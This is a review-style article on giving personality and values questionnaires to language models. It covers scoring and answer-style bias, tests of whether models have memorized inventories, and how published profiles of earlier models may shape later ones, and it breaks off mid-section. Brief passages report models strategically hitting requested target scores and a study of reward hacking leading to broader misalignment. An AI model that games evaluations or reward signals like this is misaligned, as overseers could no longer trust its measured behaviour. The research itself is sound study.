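# Memorized questionnaires and answer-style effects in repeated psychometric testing of language models

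## Giving questionnaires to language models: terms and scoring

Psychologists measure personality, values and political attitudes largely with questionnaires. A respondent rates a series of short statements, and a fixed rule turns the ratings into a score for each trait. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A study may report that a model scores high on agreeableness and conscientiousness. When the developer releases a new version, researchers often run the questionnaire again and interpret a difference in score as a change in the model.

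In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argued for giving psychometric questionnaires to language models because models learn from human writing, which carries traces of its writers' personalities, values and prejudices. A model will pick up some of these, and they may influence its output when a company uses it to screen job applicants or monitor social media posts. Pellert and colleagues considered well-validated questionnaires a more systematic probe than questions made up for the occasion. They spoke of a model's "traits" only metaphorically and left open how far a score predicts what a model does in ordinary use. They also called for "lifelong monitoring" of AI systems, which requires frozen copies of each model because a company can change an online model's output without documenting it.

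Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, collected published scores for 31 models released from 2020 to 2025 on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientiousness rose with release date by about 0.08 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.3 points on a questionnaire answered from 1 to 5. Agreeableness also rose, and neuroticism fell. Cadei and Internò interpret the trend as a drift toward pleasing people. It could also mean that newer models have memorized the questionnaires more thoroughly or use the answer options differently. Some of the trend may also come from pooling scores from several studies that used four different tests.

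*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across internet-scale text, which produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model to follow instructions and act as an assistant, often with the help of human ratings of its output. Most models that the public uses are post-trained. Both stages can introduce changes between versions, since a new model's pre-training text may contain more about questionnaires and its post-training may change how it answers them. One way to separate the effects of the two stages is to test base models alongside their post-trained versions, as *The Personality Illusion* (2025) does for six base models.

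### Items, keying and a worked score

An inventory is a published questionnaire with fixed items and scoring rules. Each item is a statement or question that the respondent answers on a rating scale, or Likert scale, which is an ordered set of options. The Big Five Inventory, for instance, has 44 items with five options from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, each a short description of a person, with six options for how similar the respondent is to that person.

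The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of such items. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire measures extraversion with ten statements, which respondents rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate) as descriptions of themselves. A high rating indicates extraversion for five of the statements and the opposite for the other five, which are called reverse-keyed. On this five-point scale, the scorer replaces each reverse-keyed answer with 6 minus that answer before adding up the ratings, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 3 stays a 3.

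The table scores one administration to an imaginary model, Model A.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party. | + | 4 | 4 |
| Feel comfortable around people. | + | 5 | 5 |
| Start conversations. | + | 4 | 4 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties. | + | 3 | 3 |
| Don't mind being the center of attention. | + | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot. | − | 2 | 4 |
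| Keep in the background. | − | 2 | 4 |
| Have little to say. | − | 1 | 5 |
| Don't like to draw attention to myself. | − | 2 | 4 |
| Am quiet around strangers. | − | 3 | 3 |

The scored values add up to 40. Under IPIP's scoring rule, this sum is the score, but many studies of models divide it by the number of items, which gives Model A an extraversion score of 4.0.

Model B answers 4 to every item. Its five forward items average 4, the same as Model A's, but its five reverse-keyed items are rescored as 2, so its full-scale score is 3.0, the midpoint. Reverse keying separates the two models because a real tendency pushes the raw answers to forward and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while a habit of giving high numbers pushes them in the same direction. The effect of the habit cancels out fully only when a scale has equal numbers of both kinds of item, and often it doesn't. In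 the same IPIP questionnaire, agreeableness has six forward and four reverse-keyed items, and emotional stability has two forward and eight reverse-keyed items.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this reasoning into a formula. They write a respondent's answer to an item as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

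where m is the midpoint of the rating scale, θ the respondent's level of the trait, k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, b is a push toward high or low answers whatever the item's content, and ε is noise. On a five-point scale a forward item therefore has an expected answer of θ + b, and a reverse-keyed item 6 − θ + b. Half the difference between the two averages, added to 3, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus 3, estimates the push. Model A has raw averages of 4 and 2, hence a trait estimate of 4 and a push of 0. Model B has averages of 4 and 4, hence a trait estimate of 3 and a push of 1.

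### One administration

Researchers have to decide how to present a questionnaire to a model, and studies differ. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, describe their procedure in unusual detail. They gave nine models seven inventories, 157 items in all, in Chinese and in English. They sent each item in a separate request, so the model had no memory of the others. Each request had a system message, which holds standing instructions, and a user message with the item, its answer options and details identifying the questionnaire. Those details might help a model recognize the inventory.

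Other researchers leave the earlier items and answers in view, as they would be for a person, so the model predicts each new answer partly from its own earlier ones. Meyer and colleagues tried both arrangements and found the same broad pattern, but this does not show that an individual model's score is the same under both.

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token; at higher settings it samples, so the same request can yield a 4 one time and a 5 the next. Meyer and colleagues used temperature 0, while Shao and colleagues kept each provider's default and ran everything five times. *The Personality Illusion* crossed three prompts with three temperatures and three repetitions, for 27 outputs per item. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025),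 a single run is not enough even at temperature 0, because rounding in the underlying arithmetic or an unannounced model update can change the output. Caching can make answers look more stable than they are, because the provider may store a reply and return it for identical requests instead of running the model again.

The last step is parsing, which means turning the output into a number. Shao and colleagues capped each reply at 32 tokens and looked for a valid option. When they found none, they sent the request again, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. A model that declined four times and then wrote "4" therefore counts as having answered 4. Even so, 13.3% of item administrations ended without a usable answer. For the extraversion scale in the table above the figure was 24.9%. (Some researchers skip the written reply and compute a score from the probabilities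 that the model assigns to the options.)

All of this treats a model as one respondent in its default state. Ye and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers prompt a single model to play many characters and analyze the results as if they came from a population. The resulting statistics reflect differences among the characters at least as much as the model itself, so they are of limited use for testing whether a new generation of a model differs from the last.

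### What goes into a score

Several things besides the intended trait can move the number at the end of this procedure. A convenient way to keep them apart is

observed score = disposition + familiarity + answer style + effects of format and scoring + missing answers + random variation

Disposition is a stable tendency to act or answer in a certain way across situations, and the score is meant to measure it. Familiarity is what the model has learned in training about the inventory's items, what they measure, how psychologists score them and what results are usual. Answer style is a tendency to choose certain answers regardless of an item's content, such as agreeing or taking the first option.

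The formula from Meyer and colleagues has terms for disposition, answer style and noise, but none for familiarity with the questionnaire, and balanced keying does not detect it. Suppose a model has learned that "Keep in the background" counts against extraversion, and that chatbots usually score high on extraversion. It can then answer 2 to that item and 4 to "Start conversations", the same pattern a real disposition would produce. Meyer and colleagues raise a similar point about answers that make the respondent look good, which their method counts as trait rather than bias. Model A's score of 4.0 is therefore good evidence against a habit of giving high answers, but not against learned answers.

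Format effects come from the wording of the instructions, the order and labels of the options, and the rule for converting answers to numbers. These choices seem to matter for models, although IPIP tells its users that they have little impact on the results, which may be fair advice for people. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions from international value surveys and placed the answers on a map that social scientists use to compare countries. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 map units, a distance comparable to that between actual countries, while another model moved by at most 0.11.

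Missing answers can change a score even when the remaining answers stay the same. Suppose a later version of Model A declines to rate its behavior at parties and around strangers, saying that it doesn't attend parties or meet anyone. Those two items had scored 3 each. The other eight average 34 divided by 8, or 4.25, up from 4 for all ten, so the new version appears more extraverted than the old. Under IPIP's summing rule, it appears less extraverted because its total falls from 40 to 34.

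Random variation is whatever differs between runs when the researcher has changed nothing.

The parts can interact, so the sum is only a guide for sorting explanations. For example, a model whose disposition already puts it at 5, the top of the rating scale, has no room to show a habit of agreeing. Nguyen and Ahmad found another interaction. One of their models sometimes refused a question about the importance of God, so they tried a paraphrase about "the role of God". The paraphrased question was the least stable of the ten, but it became the sixth least stable when they restored the original wording. This one change of format affected both the missing answers and the apparent noise.

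The difference in score between two generations of a model is the sum of the differences in each part of the score. It can be read as a change in disposition only if the other parts stayed equal or their differences cancelled out. Psychologists use the term "measurement invariance" for the condition that equal dispositions yield equal expected answers, and this condition is not guaranteed to hold when a new model is released.

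### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable, but repeated weighing on it will not reveal the error.

Test-retest reliability compares a model's answers across repeated runs of the same items, and parallel-forms reliability compares its answers across different wordings of them. Internal consistency is the degree to which answers to the items of one scale vary together across respondents. Psychologists usually summarize it as Cronbach's alpha, where values near 1 indicate close agreement. Ye and colleagues report that models often reach an alpha above 0.8 on personality inventories but do poorly across parallel forms. Test-retest reliability can be very high. Shao and colleagues found their nine models so consistent that a classifier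 could identify which model had produced a set of answers from the item answers alone, with 81 to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

We cannot tell from any of these figures where the consistency comes from. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to all 300 personality items, including pairs that contradict each other. Model B does the same, and its test-retest reliability is perfect. Answering this way makes alpha just as misleading. Across 29 personality and risk measures, alpha for the models ran from 0.85 to 0.96 where all or nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. Where the keying was balanced, the consistency fell to about zero. It stayed well above zero in people, so balanced keying alone does not explain the drop.

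A memorized answer behaves in the same way as a habitual one. If a model has learned from its training text which ratings a helpful assistant gives on this scale, it can return 40 points in every run, at any hour and temperature. Balanced keying will not lower its alpha either, because the learned answers match the keying. Refusals can also look like stability. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that a question a model never answers shows no variation, and would look maximally reliable if its variation were recorded as zero.

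Reliability is still worth checking first, since a score that changes from run to run cannot support any claim about a model. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, variation from random seeds and rewording exceeded the spread between models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. The check also has to be repeated for each release, because reliability evidence "expires with each new version" (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025).

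A questionnaire designed for language models can still be reliable without being valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an inventory built from the behavior of language models instead of human trait vocabulary. The inventory yielded five stable, reliable factors, but four of them predicted neither how people perceived the models' behavior nor objective measures of it.

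## What models know of published questionnaires

Researchers cannot use balanced keying or repeated runs to distinguish a learned answer from a disposition, so they have tried to measure models' familiarity with questionnaires directly. They usually call this familiarity "contamination", the machine-learning term for test material in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers to an exam can score well without having the skill, but a personality questionnaire has no correct answers to leak. When applied to questionnaires, the term covers four different things.

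A model can be said to know a published questionnaire in four senses. One is exposure, meaning that the items were somewhere in its training text. Another is recall, the ability to produce an item's wording on request. A model may also have scoring knowledge, such as that agreeing with "Keep in the background" lowers the extraversion score. Finally, it may use some of this when it answers the questionnaire in an ordinary test. Only use changes a score, and the other three don't guarantee it. A model can be trained on a text and retain none of it. It can work out how to score an item it has never seen from the item's wording. It could even have memorized an inventory and still answer it as it would a new one.

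Training data probably includes the items of any well-known inventory, because researchers keep reprinting them. *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (2023), a study of a word-guessing game, prints all ten items of the BFI-10, a short form of the Big Five Inventory, in its appendix. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reprints the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. Copyright probably makes some other inventories scarcer. According to *Items from Psychometric Tests as Training Data for Personality Profiling Models* (2022), only professionals can order the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, while anyone can copy the IPIP questionnaire that serves as its public substitute.

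### Five tests of familiarity

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure how well models know these questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues tested 21 models on four inventories: the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44); the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40); the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which covers five kinds of moral concern; and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model did five tasks, three times each, at temperature 0.7.

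In the reconstruction task, one of two that test recall, the model receives an inventory's name and an item number and has to write out the item. Han and colleagues discarded refusals and used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to compare the remaining attempts with the original items. A similarity closer to 1 means the two texts are closer in meaning.

In the keyword task, the model sees an item with its most informative word masked, as in "I see myself as someone who is [MASK]", where the missing word is "reserved". The score is the share of items for which the model's word matches the original:

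success rate = (1/N) Σ I(kₙ = k̂ₙ)

Here N is the number of items, kₙ is the original keyword of item n, k̂ₙ is the model's guess, and I equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A psychology expert chose the keywords, and three other annotators largely agreed with the choices.

The next two tasks concern scoring knowledge. The model first has to say which of the inventory's traits an item measures. The measure here is F1, which combines two things for each trait: how many of the items that the model assigned to it belong there, and how many of the items that belong there the model found. A perfect sorting has an F1 of 1. The model then receives an item, its trait and the answer options, and has to give the number of points each option is worth. The measure is the mean absolute error:

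MAE = (1/(N × R)) Σ |s − ŝ|

where R is the number of options, s the official score of an option and ŝ the model's. For a reverse-keyed item on a five-point scale, the correct scores from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A model that forgets to reverse them and writes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is off by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points, for an error of 2.4.

In the last task, target matching, the prompt names a trait and a score, and the model has to pick the option that yields that score. Han and colleagues requested the lowest, middle and highest score on each item. They again calculated the mean absolute error, this time between the requested score and the score of the option the model chose.

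None of these numbers means much without a baseline. For reconstruction, Han and colleagues measured how similar the items are to a short generic definition of the trait they measure. Random sorting into D traits gives an expected F1 of 1/D. Random scoring of options on a K-point scale gives an expected error of (K² − 1)/(3K), which is 1.60 for five points and 1.94 for six. For a target t, a random choice misses by

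((t − 1)t + (K − t)(K − t + 1)) / (2K)

on average. On a five-point scale this is 2.0 for a target of 1, 1.2 for a target of 3 and 2.0 for a target of 5, or 1.73 overall. On a six-point scale the overall figure is 2.17. Nobody knows how often a model with no exposure at all would guess the keywords, so Han and colleagues used the success rate at the 10th percentile of their own 21 models. They call this heuristic, since even the low scorers may have seen the items.

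The table shows their averages over the 21 models, with the baselines in brackets.

| Task | BFI-44 | MFQ | PVQ-40 | SD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (similarity) | 0.36 (0.32) | 0.17 (0.30) | 0.37 (0.41) | 0.24 (0.19) |
| Keywords (success rate) | 0.34 (0.16) | 0.35 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.41) | 0.31 (0.18) |
| Item to trait (F1) | 0.96 (0.20) | 0.95 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.10) | 0.93 (0.33) |
| Option scores (mean error) | 0.41 (1.60) | 0.70 (1.94) | 0.28 (1.94) | 0.37 (1.60) |
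| Target matching (mean error) | 0.37 (1.73) | 0.68 (2.17) | 0.35 (2.17) | 0.41 (1.73) |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular inventories, especially the BFI-44 and PVQ-40, show "strong contamination". They suggest that these two appear more often in the training text, noting that their papers have more citations (12,560 and 7,087) than those for the MFQ (4,226) and SD-3 (3,369). This explanation is plausible but fits the keyword results poorly, because the BFI-44 does no better there than the MFQ, whose paper has a third as many citations.

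### Memory or understanding

Across all inventories, the models' reconstructions have an average similarity of 0.31 to the original items, compared with 0.32 for generic definitions of the traits. A typical reconstruction is therefore no closer to the real wording than a textbook definition, so the evidence for recall is weaker than the word "contamination" implies.

GPT-5 reconstructed BFI-44 items much better than the average suggests. Han and colleagues also had a language model rate each reconstruction from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). Most models averaged below 2.1, but GPT-5 averaged 5.74. Given only "BFI-44" and an item number, it usually produced the item or a close match, which would be hard to do by guessing. It scored lower on the other inventories, averaging 4.18 on the SD-3 after refusing 69% of the requests, 2.77 on the PVQ-40 and 2.12 on the MFQ.

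A low score doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized a questionnaire either. The reconstruction task asks for items by number, so a model that had memorized all 44 items but not their order would fail it. Some models also refuse to reproduce published text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5% of the requests for BFI-44 items, yet filled in 73% of the masked keywords in the same inventory. Discarding refusals can also make the average too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similarity of 0.95 on the MFQ, by far the highest of any model, but it refused all but about 3 of 96 requests, and those 3 may well be the same item in three runs.

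The keyword task avoids most refusals, but its scores reflect both memory and guessing. The prompt doesn't name the inventory, so the model has to fill the gap from the sentence alone, and a correct answer is better evidence of memorization when the sentence allows many completions. Hundreds of words could complete "I see myself as someone who is ...", so a model that answers "reserved" was very likely trained on the item. If the masked word were "imagination" in "has an active imagination", another BFI-10 item, almost any fluent reader would get it right. PVQ-40 items are short descriptions of a person and give more context, which may be why even a model at the 10th percentile recovers 41% of their keywords.

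*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to choose the words, which is to mask only those that the context does not predict. The researchers use a small language model to find words with a low probability in their sentence, and can then drop any that other weak models guess. If a large model still restores such a word, memory is the most likely explanation. In a test on passages from novels, about 82% of the passages that this method flagged as memorized by GPT-4 came from the popular books that the researchers took to be memorized. When they instead asked GPT-4 to continue each passage, the figure was 57%, barely better than chance. Han and colleagues chose their keywords for meaning, which is nearly the opposite criterion, because the context often hints at the word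 that carries an item's meaning. Repeating their study with unpredictable words would take little work and tell us much more about recall.

The results for matching items to traits look the most impressive but are probably the least informative about memory, because the wording of items in established inventories tends to make clear what they measure. Han and colleagues take the average F1 of 0.94 to mean that models "already know" what each item measures, but the prompt lists the five traits, and a person who had never heard of the BFI could easily place "is outgoing, sociable" under extraversion. In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) had ten psychology graduate students sort items from two Big Five questionnaires and compared them with embedding models, which only represent how close sentences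 are in meaning. The embedding models did better on the short descriptions of the BFI, while the students did better on a questionnaire that describes behavior at more length. Embedding models may also have seen inventories in training, and Milano and colleagues trained one of theirs on IPIP items, but similarity of meaning still seems to be enough for much of the task.

The prompt also supplies what a model needs to score the options. It names the trait and tells the model to reverse the scores where the item requires it. A model that understands that reserved people are not extraverted can do the rest. The smallest Qwen3 model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, showed little sign of having memorized the items. Its BFI-44 reconstructions fell below the generic baseline (0.28 against 0.32), and it recovered only 21% of the keywords. Yet it scored every option correctly and missed the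 target scores by an average of 0.03 points.

Errors on this task don't necessarily mean that a model hasn't learned the scoring. The largest Llama 3.1 model had an error of 2.25 on the BFI-44, well above the 1.60 expected from random guessing. Listing the scores in the wrong direction for every item would give an error of 2.4, so this model may have learned the scores but misread the order. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.83 on the same inventory, but it had probably learned the scoring too, since GPT-4o before it and GPT-5 after it made no errors.

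### Differences between generations

For anyone comparing scores over time, changes in familiarity between releases matter more than the average level. Familiarity differs a great deal between successive models in the study by Han and colleagues.

| Model | Keywords, all four inventories | Keywords, BFI-44 | BFI-44 reconstruction, rated 1 to 6 | BFI-44 reconstructions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
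| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 1.92 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 5.74 | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 4.63 | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.64 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.39 | 1.89 | 0.0% |

OpenAI's models recovered more keywords with each generation, and most of the gain came with GPT-5. Better guessing could explain part of the gain, since GPT-5 reasons before it answers and the two earlier models do not, but it can hardly explain the jump in reconstruction from 1.92 to 5.74. On the BFI-44 at least, GPT-5 seems to remember more than GPT-4.1, so researchers can't rule out memorization as an explanation for a difference between their BFI-44 scores.

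Familiarity doesn't always rise in newer models, though. Anthropic's two models recovered almost the same share of keywords, and Google's newer model recovered slightly fewer than its older one. (The ratings for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rest on the two or so attempts it didn't refuse, so the apparent gain in reconstruction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means little.) Size can matter as much as release date. GPT-5-mini recovered 54% of the keywords, but GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, recovered 34%, which is less than GPT-4o. The largest Qwen3 model recovered 18%, while the smaller ones recovered 29% and 30%. Neither release date nor developer reliably predicts a change in familiarity, so a researcher who wants to rule one out has to measure familiarity in both models being compared.

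### From knowing to using

Suppose that a model gives a learned answer to a share w of a scale's items and answers the rest according to its disposition. If the learned answers average L and the others D, its score is

score = (1 − w)D + wL

Suppose a model's disposition would yield 3.6 on conscientiousness and its learned answers average 4.4. If w, the weight on the learned answers, is 0.41, the model scores 3.93. If w rises to 0.84 in the next generation, the score is 4.27, and the model appears 0.34 points more conscientious with no change in disposition. These values of w are the shares of BFI-44 keywords that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recovered. The apparent change is about as large as the yearly rise in conscientiousness that Cadei and Internò found across models.

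The calculation assumes that a model uses what it recalls every time, which no experiment has established. The values of D and L are also invented. Greater familiarity would leave the score unchanged if L were equal to D, and would reduce it if L were lower than D. It is also unclear where a model would learn L, because an item's text doesn't include the answer a language model should give. Published results about earlier models are one possible source.

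Han and colleagues regard target matching as evidence that models can adjust their answers strategically. GPT-5 hit every target on the BFI-44, and the average error across all models and inventories was 0.45. This is good evidence that models can adjust their answers when the prompt specifies the trait and the target score, but ordinary questionnaires specify neither. A person who can fake a personality test when asked may otherwise answer honestly. Target matching also needs little memory of the questionnaire. The largest Qwen3 model hit every BFI-44 target while recovering 14% of the keywords. To use the ability unprompted, a model would have to recognize the questionnaire or its purpose, have some target of its own, and aim for it. Han and colleagues tested none of these steps, and they leave the effect of contamination on scores to future work. Their study also covers only English items.

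Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared models' recall of questionnaire items with their answers. They had 37 models, including some from the GPT-5.4 and Claude families, play the parts of real Lithuanian employees and fill in workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian. They then asked each model for the wording of items, giving either the item's number or the previous item as a cue. No model produced more than 4.7% of the items nearly verbatim, and 22 produced none. Recall was unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled those of the employees (rank correlation −0.04). Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that verbatim memory does not explain how well the models did.

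That seems right for these translations, but it is weak evidence about the BFI-44 in English. Recall varied little, with more than half the models tied at zero, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. The GPT-5.4 and Claude models mostly replied that they didn't know the item, which could reflect caution rather than ignorance, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on masked keywords suggests. When asked for the Lithuanian items, GLM-5.1 began listing the original English ones in its reasoning. A model can remember a questionnaire's content without having memorized the wording of a translation, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of exposure.

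Some evidence that recognition affects answers comes from Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. When they rewrote established items so that the trait was less obvious, eight open-weight models answered items for the same trait less consistently. The models' answers therefore depend partly on how plainly an item shows what it measures. This may have nothing to do with having memorized the item, since an obvious new item could have the same effect. (Answers that make the respondent look good are a likely route, and a problem of their own.)

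A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same text, adding documents about a published inventory for only one of them. Both copies would then answer that inventory and new items measuring the same traits. If their scores differed only on the published inventory, familiarity would be the cause. The experiment would be expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

### Looking in the training data

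All the tests above infer exposure from a model's performance, and this inference can be wrong even when recall is perfect. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained the models from scratch, but the new models still completed about 40% of the passages. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the passages that the models could still complete after the first filter had near-copies in the training data or followed a predictable pattern, such as counting.

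Inventories have many near-copies, including short forms, adaptations and papers that quote a handful of items, so a model might recall a BFI-44 item without having seen the official questionnaire. This hardly affects the interpretation of scores, because the model is familiar with the item either way. However, it means that deleting the questionnaire from the training data might not solve the problem.

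Developers could show whether a model was exposed to a test by publishing their training data or reporting how much of the test appears in it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, reviewed the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found enough information about overlap for nine. Four of these had open training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had published overlap statistics or described how they filtered out test material. Anthropic had published no overlap analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that recovered most keywords in the study by Han and colleagues.

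Even if every developer adopted their proposal, overlap with questionnaires could still go unreported. Zhang and colleagues ask developers to report overlap for the public tests on which they publish results, and those are mostly tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A developer that never publishes a BFI-44 score would have nothing to report about the BFI-44. The usual methods also work poorly for questionnaires, because they search for strings that the test and the training data share and miss translations and paraphrases. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta for runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. "I see myself as someone who is reserved" has only 39 characters, most of which it shares with every other BFI item. The IPIP item "Have little to say" is a four-word phrase that people write for all sorts of reasons. A match on a single item therefore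 proves very little, but a document that contains ten items in the questionnaire's order is almost certainly a copy.

With open training data, outsiders can run such a search themselves, using tools like infini-gram, which can count how often an exact string occurs in trillions of tokens. *QUENCH* (2024), a benchmark of quiz questions, used infini-gram to check four large public collections of training text (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) and found no exact copies of its questions. No comparable search for the items of the BFI-44, the PVQ-40 or any other inventory seems to have been published, which is surprising because many studies mention contamination as a limitation and the search would require few resources. The evidence for tests other than questionnaires is also only indirect. For example, *GenPT* (2026) reports signs of contamination for classical projective tests, in which people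 interpret ambiguous pictures.

OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, would be a good place to start. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a text was in a model's training data, lists the corpora for each stage of OLMo 2's training, from pre-training through the examples and preference data of post-training, so that researchers can index them for infini-gram. They could count the copies of an inventory at each stage and check whether the model begins to recall it at the same stage. They could also look for post-training texts that show an assistant answering personality questions, although no keyword test would find these. The results would not carry over directly to GPT or Claude models, whose training data remain closed, but they would show how many copies a model needs before it can recite an item, and whether its answers change when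 it can.

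## Published results about earlier models as training data

A later model can also learn how earlier models scored, because papers, news reports and data files containing the results can end up in its training text. In *I got ChatGPT to do a personality test*, the psychologist Dominique Makowski described giving ChatGPT 3.5 a short IPIP questionnaire and finding it "particularly agreeable". ChatGPT often refused the ordinary instructions, so Makowski asked about trends in its training data instead, which sometimes worked. A model trained on the post could learn that ChatGPT is agreeable without seeing any questionnaire items or learning that the result depended on a special prompt.

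Memorizing BFI-44 items can change a model's answers only to the BFI-44 and closely related questionnaires, but learning that "AI assistants are agreeable" could change its answers to any question about agreeableness, including new ones. Comparing the model's answers to published and new items would therefore miss this influence.

Training on published results about earlier models may make a model more agreeable toward its users. If it does, the model's disposition has changed and a higher agreeableness score is correct. The score is misleading only if the training changes the model's answers but not its behavior.

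### From a published profile to a later score

A published profile can affect a later model's score only if the report is in that model's training text and the model learns the profile as a fact about AI assistants. The model must also treat itself as one of those assistants and answer accordingly.

For a published report on an earlier model to enter a newer model's training data, it has to predate the newer model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends, and pass the developer's filters. Timing is hardly an obstacle for recent models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives June 2026 as the stated cut-off of Anthropic's current models, and researchers had been publishing chatbots' test results for years by then. The number of such reports in a typical training corpus is unknown.

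Models seem to need variety more than repetition to learn a fact. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked it to reply as Pangolin, with a prompt that didn't mention German. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference they attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. A finding that many people have reported in their own words, such as that ChatGPT leans left, should therefore influence a model more than a single paper copied across many websites.

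For a Claude model to apply a report about ChatGPT to itself, it must also treat the report as information about AI assistants in general. This step may fail. When Berglund and colleagues identified a chatbot only by its maker, so that models had to combine two facts from different documents, the best model scored 9%.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a model that first learned about several invented chatbots and was then trained to behave like one of them, Axolotl, which replies in words beginning with vowels. As training went on, the model identified itself as the other chatbots much less often, but there was no such drop for Axolotl. Post-training a model to be helpful and polite might similarly lead it to identify with the assistants it has read about.

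*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general account of why this might happen. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, statements about AI assistants are evidence about the Assistant's character. They suggest, for instance, that if developers don't shape a model's emotional expressions, it would probably imitate those of earlier assistants. They are unsure how complete their account is.

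The last requirement is that the model acts on what it has learned. Berglund and colleagues found that models recalled a chatbot's description much more easily than they followed it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. A model trained on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior expressed this belief far more often, but the belief did not protect it from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack. Questionnaire answers are probably easier to influence, because the model only has to describe itself and can call itself agreeable without behaving that way. A published profile could therefore change a model's scores more easily than its conduct.

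Suppose all of this happens, and each new model's score depends 30% on its predecessor's published score and 70% on its own disposition. The first model in a family scores 4.2 on agreeableness. The developer then changes its post-training, so that every later model would score 3.6 based on disposition alone. The second model scores 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 3.78, and the third scores 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 3.78 = 3.65. The scores understate the real change between the first two models, then show a further drop of 0.13 between the second and third, which have the same disposition.

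In this example, copying pulls scores toward those of earlier models. It can spread a single jump over several generations, but it can't keep scores rising indefinitely while dispositions stay the same. That would require later models to learn from something more extreme than the published scores, such as headlines that exaggerate them.

### Experiments with text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the best causal evidence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model received ordinary web text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pre-training documents. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly.

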